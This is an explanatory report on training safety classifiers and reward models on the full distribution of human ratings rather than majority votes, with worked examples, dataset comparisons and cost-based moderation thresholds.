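# Training classifiers and reward models on the full distribution of human ratings instead of the majority vote

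## Ratings, label distributions and the single labels made from them

Many models that make AI systems safer or more useful learn from human judgments. A developer shows people a comment, a conversation or a chatbot's answer, asks each person to score it, and trains a model to predict such scores for new material. People may score the same item differently, so developers usually collect several scores per item. Most training methods are designed for one right answer per item, so developers reduce the scores to one. They could instead keep all the scores and train the model to predict their distribution.

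A *rater* is a person who labels or scores an item (called an "annotator" in many papers). Raters usually choose from an *ordinal scale*, a set of ordered levels, such as 0 for "not toxic" up to 4 for "extremely toxic". The most common kind is the Likert scale, familiar from questionnaires. On an ordinal scale, 4 is further from 0 than 1 is, but unordered categories such as "cat", "dog" and "bird" can't be compared this way.

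### One comment, five raters

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Five raters score an item on a scale from 0 to 4, here taken to be the toxicity of a comment. Their scores are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2. One rater in five chose level 0, three chose level 1, one chose level 2, and nobody chose 3 or 4. As shares of the five raters, that is

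[0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0]

This list is the comment's *label distribution*, the share of raters who chose each level. It omits which rater gave which score but keeps everything else.

Most pipelines then *aggregate* the ratings into a single value. A majority vote gives 1, and the average is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.0. A yes-or-no label needs a cut-off, which Zhang and Çöltekin set at (K − 1)/2 for a scale with K levels, or 2 on this scale. None of the five scores is above 2, so the comment is labelled "not toxic". None of these three results shows that two raters disagreed with the other three.

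The training target can be a single level, usually the majority vote, which is called a *hard label*, or the whole distribution, which is called a *soft label*. A hard label is equivalent to a soft label that puts all the weight on one level. For example, a majority vote of 1 is equivalent to the distribution [0, 1, 0, 0, 0], as if all five raters had chosen 1.

### What the model outputs and how training scores it

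A classifier needs no redesign to predict a distribution, because it already outputs one. Its last layer produces a raw score z for each level, which can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function then turns the raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the raw scores for the five toxicity levels are 1, 2, 1, −1 and −2. Softmax turns them into [0.204, 0.554, 0.204, 0.028, 0.010]. The software normally reports only the level with the largest share, here level 1, and discards the rest.

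During training, a *loss function* measures how far the output q lies from the target, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. The standard loss for classifiers is *cross-entropy*. With a hard label m, it depends only on the share that the model gave to that one level:

L = −ln qₘ

With a soft label p, each level counts in proportion to the raters who chose it:

L = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

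*Label Distribution Learning* (Geng, 2014) derives the hard-label formula from the soft-label one by setting one label's share to 1 and the others to 0.

The two targets train the model towards different outputs. For the output above, the hard-label loss is −ln 0.554 = 0.59, and it keeps falling towards zero as the model becomes more certain of level 1. The soft-label loss is 0.99, and its minimum is 0.95, which it reaches only when the output equals [0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0]. A more confident model that outputs [0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005] has a hard-label loss of only 0.03, but its soft-label loss is 1.86 because two of the five raters chose levels to which it assigns a probability of only 0.01 each.

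The soft-label loss equals the average of the losses against the five ratings, each treated as a hard label: (3 × 0.59 + 2 × 1.59) / 5 = 0.99. A developer who enters the comment five times in the training set, once with each rater's score, therefore minimises the same quantity as one who enters it once with the distribution.

### Where the ratings come from

Many such ratings are used to train safety classifiers, which score a text for toxicity, hate or some other harm so that a platform or chatbot operator can block it, flag it or leave it alone. The 0-to-4 toxicity ratings that Zhang and Çöltekin used come from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 17,280 people. Each participant rated 20 random comments from a pool of 107,620 collected on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+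 and people who had been harassed were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) asked raters to judge the safety of a chatbot's last response in conversations of at most five turns, in which people had tried to provoke an unsafe reply. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, reprints a mild example. After some small talk about whether the user is okay, the chatbot remarks that the user doesn't have to talk to it, and raters had to decide whether a remark like that is unsafe.

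DICES has two parts. In the larger one, raters from the United States and India gave 60 to 70 ratings to each of 990 conversations. In the smaller one, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations, and Aroyo and colleagues later removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. They note that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters. Raters answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems (16 questions in the smaller part, 24 in the larger). A rater's overall verdict is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", "unsure" if at least one answer is "unsure" and none is "yes", and "safe" if every answer is "no". DICES therefore provides a distribution over three verdicts for each conversation, but these verdicts do not grade severity the way a toxicity scale does.

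In the smaller part of DICES, just over 60% of the individual ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A trust-and-safety expert also labelled every conversation, and the expert's label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. On 30% of all conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe".

*Reward models* are the other major use of human ratings. A reward model scores an AI system's responses, and developers train the system to produce responses that score well. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents an open dataset for training reward models, built at the chip company NVIDIA. The dataset holds 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

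Wang and colleagues treated disagreement mostly as a quality problem. Three raters scored each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, for an average of 3.41 raters per response. The team kept only the three ratings that agreed best, then dropped responses on which these still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. In total, filtering removed roughly half of all annotations. The team acknowledged that raters can also differ because of real subjectivity or personal preference, and described the two-point limit as a compromise between noise and the amount of data kept.

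The reward model they trained on the result, with squared error as the loss, outputs one number per attribute, so it cannot indicate that raters were split. In June 2024 their largest model led RewardBench, the usual benchmark, which counts how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. But RewardBench fixes in advance which response is better, so a model cannot raise its score by predicting how people divide.

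The table compares these datasets and two more that Zhang and Çöltekin used. For the toxicity, offensive-language and hate-speech data, it gives the size after Zhang and Çöltekin's filtering.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Possible answers | Items | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | Online comments | 0 to 4 | about 106,000 | mostly 5 |
| Offensive language (Zhang and Çöltekin) | Short texts | no, maybe, yes | about 35,800 | 4 on average |
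| Hate speech (Zhang and Çöltekin) | Short texts | 0 to 2 | 5,990 | about 11 |
| DICES, larger part (Aroyo and colleagues) | Chatbot conversations | no, unsure, yes | 990 | 60 to 70 |
| DICES, smaller part (Aroyo and colleagues) | Chatbot conversations | no, unsure, yes | 350 | 123, or 104 after quality checks |
| HelpSteer2 (Wang and colleagues) | Chatbot responses | 0 to 4 on five attributes | 21,362 | 3 kept |

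### From one true label to a spread of opinion

Statisticians studied conflicting ratings long before machine learning researchers did. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed errors in patient records. Their best-known data come from five anaesthetists, who read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. Nobody knew the correct ratings, but Dawid and Skene assumed that each patient had one and that some anaesthetists made errors more often than others. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) reuses these data to demonstrate a software package.

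Their method starts with a rough guess at each patient's true category, for example from the raw votes. It uses that guess to estimate how often each anaesthetist mistakes one category for another, then uses those error rates to improve the guess by giving more weight to votes from reliable raters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. The result for each patient is a probability for each of the four categories, which has the same form as a label distribution but a different meaning. A value of 0.6 on level 1 is a 60% chance that level 1 is the true category, and more ratings should push it towards 0 or 1. In a label distribution, 0.6 is the share of raters who chose level 1, and it may stay at 0.6 however many more people are asked.

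Geng made this distinction when he set out label distribution learning, the task of predicting a whole distribution for each item. In his framework, each label's number is its share of a full description of the item, and every label with a share above zero is correct to that degree. Most of his 15 real-world datasets have nothing to do with disagreement (ten record the activity of yeast genes over time), but one is close to the subject of this report. It covers 7,755 films with more than 54 million ratings from Netflix users, on a scale of one to five stars, and the target for each film is the percentage of users who gave each number of stars. The films average about 7,000 ratings each, far more than items in safety datasets receive.

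The argument for keeping rater disagreement came from work on language. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. The workers all agreed on a sentence stating that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence in which antibiotics were in short supply and DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat the disease, but the sentence does not quite say so. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement "is not noise but signal", and stored the full count of votes for every sentence instead of a single answer. They did not claim that all disagreement is signal about the sentence, and they also used the vote counts to find workers who kept disagreeing with everybody else and so may have been doing a bad job.

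Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020) combined the two lines of work in *Neighborhood-Based Pooling for Population-Level Label Distribution Learning*. They treat an item's ratings as a small sample, often of only five, from the opinions of a larger population. On this view, the 0.6 in the worked example is an unreliable estimate. *Label Distribution Learning with Biased Annotations by Learning Multi-Label Representation* (2025) points out that raters' biases and limited expertise can also shift the observed distribution away from the true one, although most methods take it as accurate. Adding more raters from the same pool would not correct that shift.

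Plank (2022) gave the subject its current name, human label variation, in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that two views cannot both hold, and she reserves "error" for slips such as lapses of attention. She thinks a single true label makes sense for a question like whether an image contains a bird, but much less sense for whether a comment is toxic. She sorts existing methods into those that resolve variation, by aggregating the ratings or filtering out contested items, and those that embrace it, for instance with soft labels. In 2022 aggregation was still the most common choice. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading conferences, still object to a "ground truth" paradigm that treats human disagreement as technical noise.

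A developer who has kept the individual ratings must decide whether to train on their distribution at all, since some of the disagreement may be error and five raters are few, and, if so, which loss to use. Soft-label cross-entropy treats the levels of a scale as unordered categories. In the worked example, where nobody chose 3 or 4, the penalty is the same whether a model wrongly puts a tenth of its probability on level 4 ("extremely toxic") or on level 3, which is one step closer to what the raters chose.

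## What a majority vote, an average and a yes-or-no threshold each discard

An item's majority vote, average and yes-or-no label can each be computed from its label distribution, but the distribution can't be recovered from any of these summaries because many different distributions give the same one.

Five raters who choose from levels 0 to 4 can produce 126 different distributions. Their average can take only 21 values, from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.2. A majority vote has five possible results, and 19 distributions lead to each of them. In the other 31, two or more levels tie for first place. A yes-or-no label has two possible results.

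### Different ratings, same summary

Each row of the table shows two items with different ratings but the same summary. The yes-or-no label is "toxic" if most raters gave the item a score above 2.

| Summary | Ratings of one item | Ratings of another item | Value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 1 |
| Average | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 | 2 |
| Yes-or-no label | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 | "not toxic" |
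| Variance | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 2.56 |
| Average and variance | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 and 1 |

A comment rated 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 gets the majority label 1, although two of its five raters called it extremely toxic. The label would be the same if those two raters had chosen 0.

An average depends on every rating. It is 1 for the comment that everyone rated 1, and 2.2 for the comment with two ratings of 4. But high and low ratings cancel out, so ratings of 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4 average to 2, although only one of the five raters gave a 2.

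A yes-or-no label discards the degree of toxicity, and it also depends on whether the developer applies the cut-off before or after combining the ratings. If the developer averages the scores first, the comment rated 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 becomes "toxic", because its average is 2.8. A comment rated 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 changes in the other direction. Three of its five ratings are above the cut-off, so a majority vote labels it "toxic", but its average of 1.8 is below the cut-off. Two datasets with the same scale and the same cut-off can therefore label the same comment differently.

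The *variance* is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. It measures how widely the ratings spread but not where on the scale they lie. The variance is 2.56 whether four raters choose "not toxic" and one chooses "extremely toxic" or the reverse.

Even the average and the variance together can be ambiguous. In the last row of the table, six of the eight raters of one item agree on 2, and the other two chose opposite ends of the scale. Nobody gave the other item a 2, and its raters split evenly between 1 and 3. Both items have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. (The Opposition Index, another single number, scores how evenly raters split between the two ends of the scale.)

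How much a summary loses depends on the number of levels on the rating scale. The shares in a distribution must add up to 1, so a distribution over five levels has four free numbers, and the average and variance supply only two. On a scale numbered 0, 1 and 2, the distribution has two free numbers, so the average and variance determine it. On a yes-or-no scale, the average is the share of raters who said yes, which determines the whole distribution.

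Civil Comments, a public dataset of 1.8 million online comments, gives the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic. Researchers often reduce this fraction further, to a yes-or-no label. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, used 142,658 of these comments to test a cheap commercial moderation model, and set the hard label to toxic if the fraction was at least 0.5. This gives a comment that half of its raters called toxic the same label as one that every rater called toxic.

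### How often raters split in a cyberbullying corpus

These losses would hardly matter if raters nearly always agreed. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) counts the disagreements in Insta-CTSR, a corpus of 106,618 Instagram comments. Five crowd workers rated each comment as "not cyberbullying", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". In the examples given to the workers, calling someone an idiot is mild, intense abuse that attacks a person's beliefs is moderate, and a death threat is severe.

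A comment counts as cyberbullying if at least three of its five raters chose any of the three severity levels. This left 11,310 comments. The team used the most common severity level as the majority label. In 1,757 comments (15.5%), levels tied for most common, so the team dropped them from every comparison that needs a majority label. The other 9,553 comments divide as follows.

| How the five votes fell | Example | Comments | Share |
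|---|---|---|---|
| All five on one level | 5 moderate | 392 | 4.1% |
| Four and one | 4 mild, 1 moderate | 2,065 | 21.6% |
| Three and two | 3 moderate, 2 severe | 2,734 | 28.6% |
| Three, one and one | 3 mild, 1 moderate, 1 severe | 2,414 | 25.3% |
| No level above two votes | 2 mild, 1 moderate, 2 not cyberbullying | 1,948 | 20.4% |

All five annotators agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. For 20.4% of comments (1,948), only two of the five chose the "majority" label. Each of these must have at least one vote for "not cyberbullying", because five votes split among the three severity levels, with no more than two on any level, would have left two levels tied, and the team would have dropped the comment. Across all rows of the table, about 38% of individual votes differ from the comment's majority label.

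The label distributions that Bisharat and colleagues used are also incomplete. They cover only the three severity levels, because the team set aside the "not cyberbullying" votes. On 662 comments, three raters chose the same severity level and the other two chose "not cyberbullying". The distribution for each of these comments puts 100% on one level, as if all five raters had agreed. Leaving out those votes also raises measured agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, is 0.19 for the 9,553 comments when only the severity votes count and 0.09 when the "not cyberbullying" votes count too.

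When two raters chose different levels, those levels were one step apart 68.7% of the time. When the majority label is "mild", 96% of the dissenting severity votes are for "moderate", so few are for "severe". But when the label is "severe", 27% of the dissenting votes are for "mild", two steps away, and the label doesn't show this larger gap.

Small differences also matter when a rule depends on them. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that 42.6% of all disagreement between raters in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, was over whether a post was hate speech or merely offensive. They think raters may have different thresholds for hate speech. A platform that removes hate speech but allows offensive posts would have to decide these cases, and a majority label hides the raters' disagreement about them.

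The discarded votes may be impossible to recover from a published dataset. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, lists 48 that resolve disagreement by majority vote. Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023) say in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* that dataset creators typically remove minority views completely before publication. One of their examples is a post claiming that somebody's name can't be real because they are supposed to have a foreign one. Most raters thought the author did not intend to offend, but a minority thought the offence was deliberate. Weerasooriya and colleagues consider it dangerous to discard such votes, because abusers often word their posts so that they can deny bad intent. Preference data for reward models lose disagreement in the same way if they record only which of two responses won.

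A majority label can also depend on who was asked. If three raters choose "moderate" and two choose "severe", replacing one rater could reverse the result. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, cites a finding that changing which raters were on a jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications.

### When the discarded votes change a decision

Suppose that an operator must decide whether to block a text that may be severely harmful. Let p be the probability that it is harmful, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the operator leaves the text up, the expected cost is p times the cost of a missed harm. If the operator blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is cheaper when

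p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(missed harm)]

This is the two-class case of a general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). The rule is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost, even if another is more likely to be true. A bank, for example, can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

If a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper about fairness in Facebook's systems, derives the same threshold from the same ratio.

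If two of five raters call a text severe and three call it moderate, and we treat the share who called it severe as the probability of harm, then p = 0.4. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1 and leaving a harmful text up as a loss of 4, the expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for leaving the text up and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for blocking it, so the operator should block it. But the majority label is "moderate", so an operator who blocks only texts labelled "severe" would leave it up.

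The majority label gives the right decision if a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad, because the threshold is then 50%. Elkan points out that standard classifiers implicitly use this threshold. With five raters, the share who call an item harmful can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so any threshold between 40% and 60% gives the same decisions as 50%. The majority vote therefore gives the better decision as long as a missed harm is between two thirds and one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Outside that range, it gets some items wrong.

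A model trained on majority labels learns the probability that a *majority* of raters would call a text severe, so blocking whenever its output exceeds 20% would miss some texts that more than 20% of raters would call severe. Suppose 30% of the whole rater population would call a text severe, and the developer asks five of them at random. The chance that at least three say "severe" is only 16%. A perfectly trained model would output 0.16, so the operator would leave the text up even though 30% is above the threshold.

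Asking more raters makes this worse. If 40% of the population would call a text severe, a model trained on majority labels should output 0.32 with five raters per item, but only 0.15 with 25. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove a general version for a simplified model of labelling. As the number of raters m grows, a classifier trained on majority votes becomes overconfident, with raw scores too large by a factor that grows like √m. Developers can correct part of this overconfidence afterwards by calibration, which Bisharat and colleagues tested on the cyberbullying corpus.

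A developer who knows in advance how to weigh the two kinds of error could instead label a text "severe" whenever at least two of its five raters do. That label is enough for this particular decision, but it builds the 4-to-1 ratio into the training data, so an operator with different priorities would have to go back to the individual votes. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying such a ratio afterwards to the model's probability estimates, so that changing it requires no retraining.

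This calculation assumes that the share of raters who call a comment toxic can stand in for the probability of harm. Yadav, who uses the same threshold formula, says this is a modelling choice. If half the raters call a comment toxic, they may be divided over values, which is different from a 50% chance that removing it is objectively wrong. In that case, the calculation measures how bad each error is by the standards of the rater population. If harm is a matter of fact, the share could mislead in either direction. Two raters may have misread a joke as a threat, or three may have missed a coded threat.

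Yadav adds a third option, sending the comment to a human reviewer. The loss is 5 for a missed harm, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. If p is the share of "severe" votes, leaving the comment up has an expected loss of 5p and removing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so a review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 10% and 50%. For the text with two "severe" votes out of five, the expected losses are 2.0 for leaving it up, 0.6 for removing it and 0.5 for a review, so the operator should send it to a reviewer.

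At a share of exactly 50%, removing the comment costs no more than reviewing it, so reviewing the most divided comments does not save the most. Yadav also found in the Civil Comments data that sending reviewers the comments the calibrated model placed nearest to an even split was slightly worse than choosing comments at random (0.554 against 0.546 on a cost measure where lower is better). Sending the comments nearest to the cost threshold of 17% lowered the figure to 0.504. The operator therefore needs to know more than how much the raters disagree. On a yes-or-no question, the variance is the same whether 20% or 80% of raters said yes, but the operator should treat the two comments very differently.

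### When the most common answer is enough

Many developers do not need the information that a majority vote discards. Suppose a model earns a point whenever its prediction matches the answer of a randomly chosen rater. If it predicts level k, it is right with probability pₖ, the share of raters who chose that level, so the best prediction is the level with the largest share, the *mode*. The best prediction is 1 whether the ratings are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, and a model that also predicted the two 4s would score no higher. The same is true if the benchmark compares predictions with majority labels, as long as each item has a unique most common answer.

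*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the best single summary depends on how the forecast will be scored. The mode is best if only an exact match counts, the mean under squared error, and the median (the middle rating) under absolute error. For the ratings 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, these are 1, 2.2 and 1. So aggregating isn't a mistake in itself. The lost information matters only when somebody uses the model for a purpose that the chosen summary doesn't serve, such as deciding what to block when one kind of error is worse than the other, or showing a moderator that opinion is divided.

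Theoretical work by Cheng and colleagues also supports this reply. In their model, m raters give each item a yes-or-no label, and all of them apply the same linear rule with some random error. They compare a classifier trained on every individual label with one trained on the majority votes. Given enough items, both find the correct boundary between "yes" and "no", so majority votes are sufficient if the goal is only to put each item on the right side of that boundary.

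Training on majority votes may be less efficient than training on all the labels. With m labels per item and a model that describes the raters' errors correctly, the variance of the estimated boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/m if training uses all the labels, but only in proportion to 1/√m if it uses majority votes. This is because a majority vote is informative mainly for items close to the boundary, where it could have gone either way, and these make up only about 1/√m of the items. The gap narrows when raters are almost equally likely to give either label on most items. In experiments on two real datasets and one semi-synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on majority votes also made more errors.

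The comparison reverses if the model's assumptions about rater errors are wrong, for example because some raters are much less reliable than assumed. Beyond a certain point, extra raters then stop improving the boundary learned from individual labels, while the boundary learned from majority votes keeps improving at the slower 1/√m rate. Majority voting can therefore be safer for a developer who wants only the most common answer and has no good model of how raters err.

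## When disagreement between raters is information and when it is error

A model trained on the full distribution of ratings learns to reproduce the raters' disagreement, whatever caused it. That is desirable only if four premises hold:

1. New raters would disagree about the same items, in roughly the same proportions.
2. Most of the disagreement does not come from carelessness or from misunderstanding the task.
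3. The task asks what people think of an item, not whether a written rule applies to it.
4. The raters represent the people whose opinions matter for the model's purpose.

A dataset can satisfy only some of these. For example, if the instructions are confusing, new raters will misread them just as the old ones did, so the disagreement will recur even though it is error.

### Would new raters disagree about the same items?

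Suppose every item has a clear yes-or-no answer and each rater independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. The chance that five raters all answer correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of items will show some disagreement. These splits come entirely from rater error, so an item that split the first five raters would be no more likely than any other to split five new ones. If raters see some items differently, the same items should split again. A developer can check this by dividing the raters at random into two groups and comparing which items split each group, although five ratings per item give only a rough estimate of a split.

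Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) came close to this test in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They asked separate groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, given only a short definition. The posts that raters within each group disagreed about did not differ systematically between the two groups.

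Similar evidence comes from *natural language inference*, a task in which raters decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier dataset, ChaosNLI, with 100 new ratings for each of about 3,000 items on which the original raters had not agreed well. The new raters still disagreed on most of them. If the original disagreements had come from occasional mistakes, a large majority of the new ratings should have agreed on one answer.

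Individual raters are also consistent. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people from five datasets, including the smaller part of DICES. Adding each rater's ID number to the text made the model much better at predicting how that person would rate texts it had not seen. The ID numbers could not have helped much if people's ratings differed only by chance.

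Recurring disagreement rules out random slips, but not systematically bad work. A rater who always clicks "safe", for example, is also consistent. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters from DICES who gave every conversation the same label, and others who worked suspiciously fast.

### Separating error from variation

Like Dawid and Skene, Raykar and colleagues assume in *Learning from Crowds* (2010) that each item has one true label, and they estimate the raters' error rates while training the classifier. Researchers who treat the distribution of ratings as the ground truth reject that assumption for subjective tasks. Plank, who shares their view, still lists telling errors apart from real variation as an open challenge.

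Researchers often can't tell from the ratings alone whether disagreement reflects differing opinions or error. If the same 40% of raters keep disagreeing with the other 60%, a method that assumes one true label can assign the 40% high error rates, even if they hold a different opinion. A model trained on the raw distribution instead fits every rating error as if it were an opinion. To separate the two, researchers need more information, such as the raters' reasons or the groups they belong to.

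Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four raters label 500 items from ChaosNLI and write a one-sentence explanation for every label, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which uses the dataset as a case study, notes that such explanations capture a rater's reasoning at the time instead of a justification made up afterwards. At least a month later, the same four raters reviewed all the pairs, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They were not told who had written the explanations. A label counts as an error if every rater who had given it rejected their own explanation.

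In one item, the text says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per preprint, and raters had to decide whether this implies that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two raters answered "neither", because the text gives only the lowest price. One answered "contradicts" and one answered "follows", but both rejected their own explanations in the second round. The review changed the label distribution from 25% "follows", 50% "neither" and 25% "contradicts" to 100% "neither". A model trained on the original distribution would have learned a disagreement that half of the raters no longer supported.

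Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a different test, keeping an explanation if at least two of the other three raters accepted it. The table shows how much disagreement remained after each review. It counts a label once per item, however many raters gave it.

| Labels kept | Number of labels | Labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
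| Labels that their own authors still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that the other raters accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By the raters' own judgment, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. Full agreement would have produced one label per item, and the number of labels beyond that fell by about a third when raters reviewed their own work and by nearly two thirds when others reviewed it. So error and real differences of judgment each accounted for a good deal of the disagreement, but the proportions depend heavily on who decides what counts as an error. In the newspaper example, two of the other raters accepted the "contradicts" explanation that the rater who wrote it had rejected.

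These figures are not an estimate for safety data. The ChaosNLI items were chosen because raters disagreed on them, and the four raters were the paper's first author and three master's students in computational linguistics. Hurried crowd workers may make more mistakes. On the other hand, a rater can recheck whether a statement follows from a text, but it is harder to say what would make someone's view of an offensive joke a mistake. The method is also slow. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the labels and 15 on the review, for a total of 164 hours on 500 items. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the errors instead, GPT-4 did best but fell short of humans.

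*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses the raters' backgrounds instead of their reasons. It assumes that each group of raters, such as an age group, has its own true label for every item. Each rater has a reliability θ, the probability of giving their group's true label. The rest of the time, the rater answers from personal habit, regardless of the item. NUTMEG estimates the group labels and the reliabilities together, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for a single set of true labels.

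Suppose five raters judge whether a comment is offensive. Four belong to a larger group and answer "no", and one belongs to a smaller group and answers "yes". Each has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that they give the true label 90% of the time and pick an answer at random the rest of the time, so each matches the true label 95% of the time. If there is only one true label and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is "yes" is about 1 in 7,000. NUTMEG infers a separate label for each group, and gives the smaller group's label a 95% probability of being "yes". If the dissenting rater's reliability were 0.2, that probability would fall to 60%. NUTMEG can therefore preserve a minority's opinion while giving little weight to a careless member of that minority.

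Ivey and colleagues first tested this on simulated data, with 150 raters in two groups (80% and 20%), 500 items and five ratings per item. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters answered at random. The older methods, including those of Dawid and Skene and of Raykar, recovered the larger group's labels but did worse on the smaller group's as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its reliability estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar older method. But the simulated raters behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, so this result mainly confirms that the method works when its assumptions are true.

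Recovering a small group's labels takes many more ratings per item. NUTMEG recovered 92% of the smaller group's labels from five ratings per item when the group made up 30% of raters. When it made up 10%, even 15 ratings per item were not enough to reach that accuracy. With 15 randomly chosen raters per item, about one item in five would have no rater from a group that small.

Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, reduced to yes or no, and compared the predictions with unfiltered ratings from people whose ratings were not used in training. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's group labels predicted the distribution of ratings more accurately than those trained on majority votes or on every rater's labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about offensiveness did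 not divide by group in these data. For example, some raters objected to an encouraging remark because it contained vulgar language.

In the politeness test, even majority votes often gave better results than keeping every rater's labels. This result may not extend to all training on full distributions, because the comparison used a model with a separate output for each rater, and each rater had rated only about 50 items. Ivey and colleagues did not test a shared model trained on soft labels, which would not have to learn each rater's habits from so few examples.

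NUTMEG also only partly relaxes the assumption that each item has one true label. It still assumes one true label within each group, so two members of the same group who sincerely disagree can't both be right. If most of the disagreement lies within groups, a developer who wants the full distribution loses much of it.

### Opinions and written rules

Even careful, sincere ratings can be the wrong training target. Röttger and colleagues distinguish *descriptive* annotation, which asks raters for their own views, from *prescriptive* annotation, which asks them to apply a single view set out in the developer's guidelines. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive data, while a social media company enforcing its own content policy needs prescriptive data.

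Röttger and colleagues also had a group of 20 people apply detailed guidelines to the same posts. In this group, two raters agreed on a post 94% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement above chance, was 0.78. The group that gave personal opinions agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20, and the group that had only a short definition agreed 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Raters who receive only a label name and a sentence of explanation apparently fall back on their own opinions, even if the developer meant them to apply a common standard. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets don't specify which of the two raters should do, and therefore neither survey opinions properly nor apply one standard consistently.

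Training on distributions can cause problems when a safety policy's author has a definite answer in mind. Suppose a policy prohibits offensive language, but its author means to allow quotations in lessons about racism. Two of five raters label such a quotation a violation. The soft label is then 40% "violation", and a model trained on many such labels would learn to give similar quotations about a 40% probability of being violations. An operator who blocks anything above 20% would therefore block lessons that the policy allows.

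In prescriptive annotation, disagreement is a sign that raters have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. A developer can use it to find items that need checking. The majority vote on such an item may be right, but it will be wrong if most raters misread the guidelines. In either case, the remedy is to ask the author of the guidelines for the right answer, correct the labels and improve the guidelines. Disagreement can also justify a soft label that expresses uncertainty about the right answer, as in Dawid and Skene's method, but a developer who can find out the answer has no reason to keep that uncertainty in the data.

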